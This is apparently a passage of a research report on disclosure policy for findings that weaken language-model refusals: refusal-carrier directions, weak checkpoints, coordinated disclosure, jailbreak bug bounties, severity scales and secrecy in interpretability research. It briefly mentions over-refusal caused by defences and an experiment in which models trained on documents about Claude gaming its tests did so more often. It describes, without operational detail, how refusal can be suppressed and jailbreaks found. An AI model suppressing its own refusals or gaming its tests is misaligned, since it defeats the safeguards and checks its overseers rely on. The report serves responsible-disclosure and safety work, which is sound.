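Lent and colleagues advise researchers to release proof-of-concept code "when appropriate" and otherwise to explain in the paper why they withheld it. Under this advice, Lan and colleagues would need to give a specific reason for leaving the intervention code off their list of releases. Lent and colleagues also suggest that authors who withhold code ask whether to publish the finding at all. In refusal research the answer will often be yes, because the finding is useful to developers even without the code.

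The main reply to these arguments is that a model's refusal may be harder to repair than software once a flaw is published. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure works well for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw may run all through a model, or that fixing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. Retraining can also cause new problems, such as the over-refusal that followed several of the defences described earlier.

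A closer parallel may be a flaw in physical locks, which Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. Copies of an open-weight model are scattered in much the same way. But the owner of a bad lock, like the user of most software, benefits from installing the fix, while someone who runs a model to get harmful answers has no reason to install a version that refuses more reliably.

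### A carrier in an open-weight model

When a team finds a refusal carrier in a popular open-weight model, one argument for publishing it is that attackers would find it anyway. This argument is fairly strong for capable attackers, since methods and code for finding such directions are already public. It is weaker for people who could run a finished script but couldn't write one, and they would gain most from a full release.

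The objection to secrecy applies here too, because the team can't protect a fact that anyone with the weights can rediscover. A company building a product on the model also needs to know that anyone with a copy may be able to weaken the model's refusals. But the company can learn this from the general result, and knowing the carrier's exact location would do little more to correct its false confidence.

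The argument that defenders need working code applies only partly here. No patch will reach most of the copies already in circulation, so the code mainly helps the developer preparing the next version. That developer needs code for measuring carriers in the new weights, since the carriers may have moved. Ready-made code for suppressing refusal could be used to test a repair, but it would be more immediately useful to an attacker.

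Replication doesn't require full release. Every team can start from the same public weights, so researchers need to share their method, settings and measurement code but not an altered copy of the model. Other teams can then check whether the direction affects refusal, including by testing whether strengthening it makes the model refuse more. To confirm that refusal can be suppressed, they would have to suppress it themselves, but they could do this privately and report only the refusal rates.

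### A checkpoint that only its authors hold

Attackers can't independently find the weak points of a checkpoint they don't have. They could cheaply train one similar to the R2D2 model that Lan and colleagues studied, but they would have little reason to do so, since ordinary chat training left the same base model more vulnerable to replayed attacks. For the same reason, releasing this weak checkpoint would probably do little harm. Releasing a large developer's private checkpoint could do more harm, since it might be far more capable than anything an attacker can download.

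The argument about busy defenders supports releasing the testing code but not the weights. Other developers who use the same training method could run the code on their own checkpoints, but nobody outside the team has to defend a checkpoint that only the team uses.

Publishing the weakness while keeping the weights private is also not security through obscurity in the usual sense, because everyone knows that the flaw exists. The researchers rely on controlling a file, much as a bank relies on controlling its keys. This can still fail if someone steals or leaks the file, but it doesn't encourage anyone to believe that the checkpoint is strong.

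Of the arguments for publishing everything, only replication supports releasing the checkpoint itself. A second training run could become weak at a different step, which would not show whether the first team had made a mistake. Another team would need the original weights to repeat the measurements on the same model. Giving the weights to researchers who apply, as the Grover team did early on with its largest model, would largely meet this need. However, the original team would then decide who may check its work, and any recipient could make the weights public permanently.

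## The case for telling developers first

Researchers who find a weakness can publish everything, withhold some of it, or publish later. The usual practice in computer security, known as coordinated disclosure, is to tell the company responsible for a flaw, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. The public still learns about the weakness, but the developer gets a head start on attackers. For research on refusal, the value of that head start depends on whether researchers can reach the developer and whether the developer can use the time to fix anything.

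### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC, the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as a cycle in which whoever knows about a flaw keeps working out what to do next and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

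A researcher can write directly to the company or ask CERT/CC for help. As CERT/CC explains, its staff first check the report and may turn it down if the flaw is minor or time is short. If they accept it, they contact the company and set an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it from the public. The company develops and tests a patch during the embargo. CERT/CC also helps alert other companies whose products contain the flaw, so that they can get the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The researcher and the company usually see a draft of the public notice one or two weeks before it appears. The notice describes the flaw and how to get the patch or limit the damage.

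CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* ends the embargo 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires deep changes, such as to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC keeps a deadline because people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to make a company act. If the company never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes. The researcher can still publish at any time.

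Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers who study the security of language technology contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. None of the 80 papers in their survey had done this. The recommendation is close to ordinary practice, since CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any such figure as a starting point for negotiation. Lent and colleagues give a 2024 paper on stealing part of a commercial language model as a good example. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

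The wait need not delay an academic team much. Peer review often takes about as long, so a team can send its report to the developer on the day it submits the paper. The wait would mainly delay a team that wanted to post a preprint immediately.

### Reporting a flaw to an AI company

Coordinated disclosure requires a company that accepts reports and eventually lets the researcher publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies mostly do neither. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They write about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, but researchers who study a model's internals face many of the same obstacles.

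Many companies have no suitable channel. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

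A report sent to a developer's contact address may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address for reporting problems with its models to describe a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

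One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, and someone there may have read this one and acted on it. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is coming or when it would be safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect companies may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, though they offer no direct evidence that it explains the silence here.

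Where a channel exists, its terms can prevent publication. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it expressly consents. OpenAI's terms cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

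A team that reported a refusal carrier on such terms could not publish its paper without the company's permission, and might be unable to warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep a dangerous jailbreak secret until the developer has had time to fix it. They object to secrecy that continues afterwards, since by then it mainly protects the company's reputation.

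The developer also decides how serious each report is, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. Companies like to say that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave reports that even FAR.AI, which has many contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings and fix problems on their own timetable. Both authors have an interest in better terms for researchers, and some of their evidence comes from their own experience. Their case on confidentiality is stronger because it relies on the wording of the agreements.

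They ask developers to make several changes now. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about their work, and describe it in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers should also publish their grading criteria, keep their reporting channels open all year, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade each report against a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers pay into, and release statistics on how long developers took to fix each model. CERT/CC already does much of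 this for software, but the clearinghouse would add payment and independent grading.

### Google's objection

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme, which pays up to $20,000 for other flaws in its AI products. The company said a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct people with concerns about unsafe content to the feedback tools inside Google's products. These tools record details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

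Google is right that the details matter. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also said that they needed to know a model's version and how the user had reached it, and most reporting forms asked only for the model's name. But a form could ask for the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found no place to describe the method behind a harmful response. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

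The feedback tools would be even less useful to someone who had found a refusal carrier, because the finding concerns the model's internal activity across many requests and there is no single response to flag.

### One report for many recipients

The same weakness can affect several companies' models, and a researcher may then have to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* had proposed standard reports and a central body to route them to everyone affected.

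FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is a step towards this. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A team reporting a refusal carrier would normally answer no, yes and no. If the last answer is yes, the form shows guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing or submitting such material may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

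The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, government agencies and databases to send it to. The reporter can change the selection or just download the report. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so it avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws, which Longpre and colleagues recognise would attract attackers. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have to protect such a collection.

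Researchers could report to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports and, if they see good reason, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC would then follow its own deadline rather than leave the timing to the developer.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, but left it to future work to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster handling. The tool also can't make a developer respond.

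### Grading a flaw by what it adds

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 model. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. It also outlined a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a new programme for reporting them.

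Anthropic later published a fuller draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers jailbreaks used to get help with cyberattacks and has four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
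| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

The four scores together give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

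Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would count as severe. The capability gain would be zero if a jailbroken model found it today, because every scanner now detects it.

This way of grading also favours Anthropic's account of the June incident. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. These results suggest that the bypass added little, but Anthropic ran the tests and helped to write the scale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, instead proposes that US government agencies reproduce and assess reported jailbreaks. Either arrangement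 would be better than secret criteria, because outsiders could at least dispute a grade on stated grounds.

The scale deals with prompting, but its reasoning also applies to findings about refusal. Publication makes a finding more severe only when the finding gives attackers something new. In that case, the public technique gets the full score for discoverability, which can turn a moderate problem into a severe one. This is a good reason to let the developer fix the problem first. CNAS also makes a distinction that suits this field, between publishing a technique and publishing a working prompt, which lets more people use the technique.

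Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5 also avoids the worst of the confidentiality problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of one model, but it shows that a developer can receive sensitive reports without silencing the people who send them.

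### When a finding about refusal is new enough to report

*BioRefusalAudit*, a paper on refusal, recommends telling the developer before publication if later work finds a new mechanism that others could exploit. Its example is a direction in the model's activity that someone could suppress to disable refusal, which this report calls an attack-sensitive refusal carrier. The project published its own results openly because it had found no previously unknown vulnerability, only behaviour that ordinary testing would reveal.

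The first half of the rule is too lenient on authors. One of the models in the study refused 65 of 75 biology prompts in their standard format and none when the formatting changed. Anyone could have observed this, but the developer may not have. Emailing the developer would have taken little effort and need not have delayed publication.

Whether developers should be told first depends on what counts as a new finding. The general mechanism has been public since Arditi and colleagues tied refusal to a single direction in 13 open models. If every newly located carrier counts as new, nearly every paper in this field should go through coordinated disclosure, although most developers would learn little beyond what they could measure themselves. It makes more sense to embargo only findings that change what an attacker can do, such as a carrier in a model on which the known methods had failed, or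 an intervention that preserves the model's other abilities when earlier ones had damaged them.

Lan and colleagues' interventions would not qualify for early disclosure to developers, because they did not amount to a working bypass. The team also found that replayed attacks badly understated a checkpoint's weakness. That finding could correct a developer's false confidence, which is a reason to tell developers promptly but not to withhold it from everyone else.

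### A closed model

Coordinated disclosure works best for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer can add a filter, retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and every user gets the change at once. These fixes can be quick. In its June response, Anthropic trained a new filter within 18 days of the export controls, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, a drawback similar to over-refusal.

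A filter stops users from getting a harmful answer through the product, but it leaves the refusal carrier unchanged, so it would not help if someone stole the weights. Repairing refusal itself probably means retraining, which may take longer than 90 days. CERT/CC allows extra time for deep changes to software, and this is a reasonable precedent, provided that the researchers and the developer agree on a new date and the developer can't keep postponing it.

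Outsiders can rarely find a carrier in a closed model, because they can't see its internal activity. Those who can are mostly employees and invited testers, who will normally tell the developer first anyway. Their contracts may determine whether they can tell anyone else, so the right to publish afterwards is the important part of coordinated disclosure for them.

A company may train small open-weight models and large closed ones in similar ways, so a weakness that outside researchers find in the open model could also exist in the closed one. That alone is a good reason to send the company the result before publication, since it can check the closed model and the researchers can't.

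### An open-weight model already downloaded

An embargo can protect people who use products built on the model. It gives companies that host the model time to add filters or switch to another one, and it gives the original developer time to train the next version differently. It does little to stop someone who already has a copy of the model and could find the carrier on their own.

Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the model. For a small developer, this can mean emailing the researchers who wrote the model's paper or posting on the page where people download the model. A public post may be fine for a general warning, but sensitive details should go by private message, because posting them would defeat the purpose of an embargo.

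Reaching the companies that have built products on the model is harder. CERT/CC tries to warn such companies about software flaws, but the makers of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. Telling more companies also makes the finding more likely to leak. FLARE-AI may eventually help, but Longpre and colleagues say they have yet to address flaws that spread through fine-tuned versions of a model.

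Lent and colleagues point out that researchers face pressure to test ever more models, while each disclosure takes personal correspondence. A study of 13 models might involve several developers with different timetables. Sending them all one summary with a shared publication date would keep the work manageable.

A full 90 days' notice is hard to justify if the developer has no plans to release a new version and the companies using the model can add filters within a few weeks, because a shorter period would give them most of the benefit. If a new version is about to be released, delaying publication until then would make sense, because the developer could fix the weakness before anyone downloads the new weights.

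### A checkpoint trained by the researchers

Lan and colleagues trained their weak checkpoints themselves and have kept them private. With no outside developer to notify and no users to protect, an embargo would only delay the paper. Many of the models in the survey by Lent and colleagues were also ones that researchers had trained themselves, which partly explains why nobody reported a disclosure.

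The researchers who introduced R2D2 could still use an early warning. They could test whether the same pattern appears in their own runs, and advise users to build adaptive attacks against several checkpoints before choosing one. The developer of the base model probably has less use for a warning, since the weakness appeared during training that somebody else carried out. None of this requires secrecy, so Lan and colleagues could send the R2D2 researchers the paper on the day it is published.

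The answer would change if a company had used R2D2 to train a model the public can use. The company might have chosen its checkpoint based on replayed attacks, in which case it would need time to run adaptive attacks and perhaps replace the model. Lan and colleagues would also become developers if they later released their own checkpoints. Anyone who found a new weakness would need a way to reach them, so the download page should include a contact address.

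## The case for keeping some findings private

An embargo ends when the developer has a fix or the deadline passes. Some researchers go further and argue that certain findings about a model's internals should stay within a trusted group indefinitely, or that nobody should share them at all.

Most of this argument comes from a debate about interpretability research, mainly mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network that produce its answers. Participants worried mostly that their findings would help companies build more capable AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. They were not discussing the removal of refusal, so only some of their arguments apply to refusal carriers and weak checkpoints.

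### The worry about capabilities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under the policy in its *2018 Update*, MIRI keeps most results internal unless staff explicitly decide to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's main reason for keeping findings private was that nobody can tell in advance where a deep insight will lead. It might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which bounds a computer's rounding errors but doesn't speed up any calculation, or like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to discovering programs that can. MIRI would gladly publish the first kind but was unsure about the second. It also found that secrecy helped researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas whose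 consequences they hadn't worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, reject a single rule for all findings and would decide each case by how much the finding advances alignment relative to capabilities. They favour publishing by default, because alignment needs many people building on each other's work, and authors take more care over work that others will read. But they also list several ways a finding could make AI more capable. It could improve a network directly, though they knew of no example. It could inspire someone else's improvement, which had happened at least twice. It could also give developers better tools for diagnosing a model, which would reduce trial and error.

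Hobbhahn and LawrenceC suspect that these risks grow as the work becomes more useful. A tool that explained a network well would help people make it both safer and more powerful, so the lack of harm so far may only mean that the tools are still poor. They also expect a few findings to account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about whether to publish a major one.

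Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director in 2020, wanted interpretability researchers to go private before they found insights that would greatly improve AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth, but expected the insights to come before interpretability had made AI safe. Once private, researchers would share freely within a network of organisations whose members had promised not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. Soares thought it much more important to close research aimed directly at capabilities.

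### An architecture that drew on interpretability

The Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) paper of December 2022 made the worry concrete. It proposed a new design for language models. In the usual design, the computation needed to relate every part of a text to every other part grows with the square of the text's length. H3 uses a component whose computation grows more slowly, so it can handle longer texts.

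*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) traces part of the inspiration for H3, a model design, to Anthropic's research on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The H3 team used that research to sketch how a small conventional model could look up an item it had already seen. The paper on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3, also credits interpretability research. The case study's author doubts that either paper will bring advanced AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing more seriously after finding them.

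LawrenceC replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for gains, none of which, as far as LawrenceC knew, had lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the charge that it has achieved little, and counts H3 among many improvements that interpretability has made possible. If that defence is right, publishing interpretability research can make AI more capable.

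### The arguments for openness

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, had earlier emphasised the other side by comparing interpretability research with biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study it helps attackers first, because the virus exists at once and the vaccine may never arrive. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses, however, protects people without creating a new threat. Hobbhahn thinks much interpretability research favours defenders in a similar way. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can act immediately, whereas using the same insight to build a more capable model takes further work. Developers can also improve a model by trial and error, but Hobbhahn doubts that they can make it safe without understanding it. Hobbhahn still allows for exceptions and suggests sharing some results only with a select group.

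Several people who commented on the 2023 post thought it too cautious. One argued that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing would help safety relatively more than capabilities. The same commenter would withhold a result if there were a specific reason to expect harm, as with nuclear fission and the bomb, but not physics in general just because somebody might use it for a weapon. An academic in Melbourne pointed out that researchers will publish something anyway, and that it might as well be interpretability.

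Another objection was that secrecy does more harm if the field advances through tools than through single insights, because tools improve when thousands of people use them and fix small faults. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Hobbhahn and LawrenceC consulted, opposed secrecy on the grounds that the field is very important and doesn't yet work well. James Payor, who disagreed with the critics, thought that work designed to attract attention would mostly attract people who wanted to build stronger models.

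The field has remained fairly open. Anthropic's interpretability team was still publishing results in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that it compared to preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, though outsiders can't tell what it held back. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how another team turned to tasks that test progress on safety problems in today's models. As the tools become more practical, researchers can rely less on the argument that publishing is safe because the tools don't work well.

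### Which arguments apply to refusal

Hobbhahn's main argument is weaker when the finding concerns a refusal carrier. Building a more capable model takes money, staff and further research, but someone who already has an open-weight model may have little left to do once someone else has located the carrier. The developer's job is harder because a repair must also avoid over-refusal. The argument is stronger for weak checkpoints, because a developer who learns of one before release can release a different one.

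Some of the advice about which topics are safe to study may be backwards for refusal. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, consider it much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because knowing how it plans could help people improve its planning. A commenter on the H3 case study also recommended studying values, and praised a method that steers a model by adding a direction to its internal activity. This advice is sensible for someone worried about capabilities, but a model's refusal of harmful requests is much like one of its values, and intervening on such directions can weaken refusal as well as strengthen it.

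MIRI's point about unpredictable consequences hardly applies to refusal carriers, because it is easy to see why an attacker would want to know about them. Researchers can therefore judge each finding separately instead of keeping everything secret by default. The point that authors can't take back a publication fully applies, and so does Mckernon and Shovelain's view that detailed findings about one model, such as a carrier's location, are less risky than general ones.

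Hobbhahn and LawrenceC also mention that if researchers publish all their safety tests, developers may train models to pass those tests. They consider this problem minor, but it matters more here. The R2D2 model's results at step 250 showed how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. Evaluators could keep some attacks private for later tests, although building new attacks would achieve much the same thing.

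*Consider keeping your threat models private* (2025) raises the further possibility that models will learn dangerous behaviour from public descriptions of it. It discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained models on documents claiming that Claude often games its tests to earn reward. In the largest model, this roughly doubled the rate of such behaviour. However, the documents ran to about 112 million words, and Anthropic's standard later training cancelled the increase, so a few papers on refusal seem unlikely to have a comparable effect. The paper concludes that most discussion can stay public.

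### When private circulation would help

The best findings to share only privately are those that apply to many models and have no known fix. Suppose a team found a way to suppress refusal that worked on most open-weight models, left their other abilities intact and defeated every known defence. An embargo would have no natural end, because no developer could promise a fix. Publication would immediately help anyone who already had one of the models. Instead, a small group of developers and academics could look for a training method that resisted the technique, and meet every few months to decide whether secrecy still made sense.

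A weakness shared by many models might not stay secret, since other people have many chances to find it. MIRI acknowledges that a longer delay makes independent discovery more likely. Private circulation would gain some time, but that helps only if somebody works on a repair in the meantime.

Secrecy offers little protection when others can easily reproduce a finding, such as a refusal carrier in a popular open-weight model. Sharing the finding only on a private mailing list would mainly exclude people who might check it.

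Stephen Casper, another researcher consulted for the 2023 post, suggested that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. That is reasonable advice for an academic considering work on a new universal attack, but poor advice for a company testing its own model before release, because the company needs to know the model's weaknesses even if nobody else should.

### What secrecy costs

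Fewer people can check private findings. MIRI expected its policy to reduce feedback from outsiders, make it harder to recruit researchers, and leave donors unable to tell whether the work deserved support. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the unpublished project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since plenty of open research fails too, but outsiders who hadn't seen the work couldn't help explain it. In refusal research, a judge that counts gibberish as a harmful answer could lead a group working in private to spend months defending against an attack that never worked.

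Secrecy can also slow defences. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), an essay about safety work that leading AI companies don't publish, points out that one company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer. Companies also duplicate each other's research. Outsiders must guess what the companies are doing, and may neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is already working on it.

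Access is unequal because people mostly share private findings with those they already know. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC say that people who share drafts privately usually leave out newcomers. A small company that builds products on an open-weight model could be badly affected by a weakness and never hear about it. The same is true of researchers working on languages in which models refuse less reliably.

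Outsiders also can't see what a group is withholding or why. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that companies should keep some material private, including methods that bypass the safeguards of capable deployed models. But a company may also stay silent about an unsolved problem because disclosing it would look bad. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reported pushback there against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, said that most of its research relevant to such risks was published. Their experiences may have differed, but an outsider can't tell how common either was. It would be just as hard to check the reasons of a company that withheld a refusal carrier and cited safety.

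### Between secrecy and publication

Researchers can widen the audience gradually. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC describe a progression from a private document for a few trusted people to a specialist forum, a public preprint and a conference paper. For a dangerous finding about refusal, only the private document offers much protection, because anyone can read the forum.

A group can also delay publication for a fixed period. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become especially careful with papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A delay can therefore serve commercial purposes as easily as safety, and a group that delays a paper for safety reasons should say what it expects to happen during the delay.

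Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives detailed rules for vetted sharing. The AI safety company wrote them for information that could speed up AI capabilities, but a team studying refusal could adapt them. The company classes each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups about a private one. A written list records who knows about each project and what they may tell others, and one coordinator has access to everything. Before a private project becomes public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy.

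Conjecture keeps its lists short because every extra person makes a leak more likely. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it is

pⁿ.

If each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping a technique secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 74%. If each person's chance is 95%, the group's chance falls to 21%, compared with 77% for a group of five. A large network like the one Soares wants could still be useful for sharing general insights, but it would be a risky place to share a technique that could do harm after a single leak.

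Under Conjecture's rules, people who don't need to know ideally wouldn't learn even how many secret projects exist, although staff should admit to following a secrecy policy if asked. A team withholding a finding about refusal could be more open by announcing that the finding exists, how many people have seen it and when the team will reconsider publishing it. The announcement might prompt attackers to start looking, so for the most serious weaknesses it could be better to tell an independent auditor instead.

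*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes such audits, in which outsiders would read a company's unpublished safety research under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor could check whether a withheld weakness is real, whether it justifies secrecy and whether anyone is trying to fix it. Companies have also begun to share some information with each other. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement, drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to the most advanced AI. The public description doesn't make clear how binding the agreement is, and it doesn't appear to cover ways of reducing the risks. Academics and small developers of open-weight models would need another way to share information, such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

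## How much publication helps attackers

All four views on publication depend on how much it would help attackers. Nobody could responsibly test this directly, because that would mean giving a paper on refusal carriers to some would-be misusers and keeping it from others. Researchers can instead split the question into parts that are easier to judge, and look at what has happened since people began removing refusal from open-weight models.

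### A framework for weighing both sides

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a finding will, on balance, increase or reduce the harm people deliberately do with it. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing. The table lists their factors and applies each to a refusal carrier in a popular open-weight model. The last column is a judgement about refusal research and does not come from their paper.

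| Factor | What it asks | A carrier in a popular open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers: counterfactual possession | Would attackers discover the knowledge themselves, or get it from each other? | Probably, since the methods for finding carriers are public |
| Attackers: capacity to absorb and apply | Will they read and understand it? Does it contain all they need? Does defensive knowledge convert into an attack? | Depends on whether the authors publish a description, code or a finished tool |
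| Defenders: counterfactual possession | Would defenders have had the insight, or known about the problem, anyway? | The developer could measure the carrier and should already know that people remove refusal |
| Defenders: capacity to absorb and apply | Can they understand and use the finding? | Good at a large developer, poor at a small company using the model |
| Resources for finding solutions | How many more people will work on a fix? | Perhaps a few research teams |
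| Availability of solutions | Is the weakness superficial or fundamental? Can defenders detect the attack, or will it overwhelm them? | Uncertain, and nobody can watch a model that runs on a private computer |
| Difficulty of spreading a solution | Can one party impose it? Will users adopt it? | High, because nobody controls the existing copies |

Shevlane and Dafoe add that all the other factors matter more when the stakes are higher. Publishing a finding about a model that can give serious help with a weapon can do more harm, and more good, than publishing the same finding about a weak model.

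Knowledge used to defend a model's refusals is unusually easy to use in an attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes how to find where refusal can be controlled in newer kinds of language model, and calls its method "symmetric by construction" because defenders and attackers need to find the same place. By contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people build better bunkers.

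"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason doesn't apply well to refusal, which is a technical protection that developers can at least try to improve. However, solutions are also difficult to spread in the case of refusal.

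### Who gains most from a paper

Publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Someone who can't follow the paper gains nothing from it, and an expert who would soon have made the same discovery gains only a little time. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

Different kinds of release help different people. A new scientific insight mainly helps skilled researchers who had not quite reached it themselves. Code helps people who can run a program but couldn't write it from the description. Trained weights help people who can't afford the computing needed for training, and if somebody has removed the model's refusal, the user needs hardly any skill. A single release can contain all three, so authors should consider each part separately.

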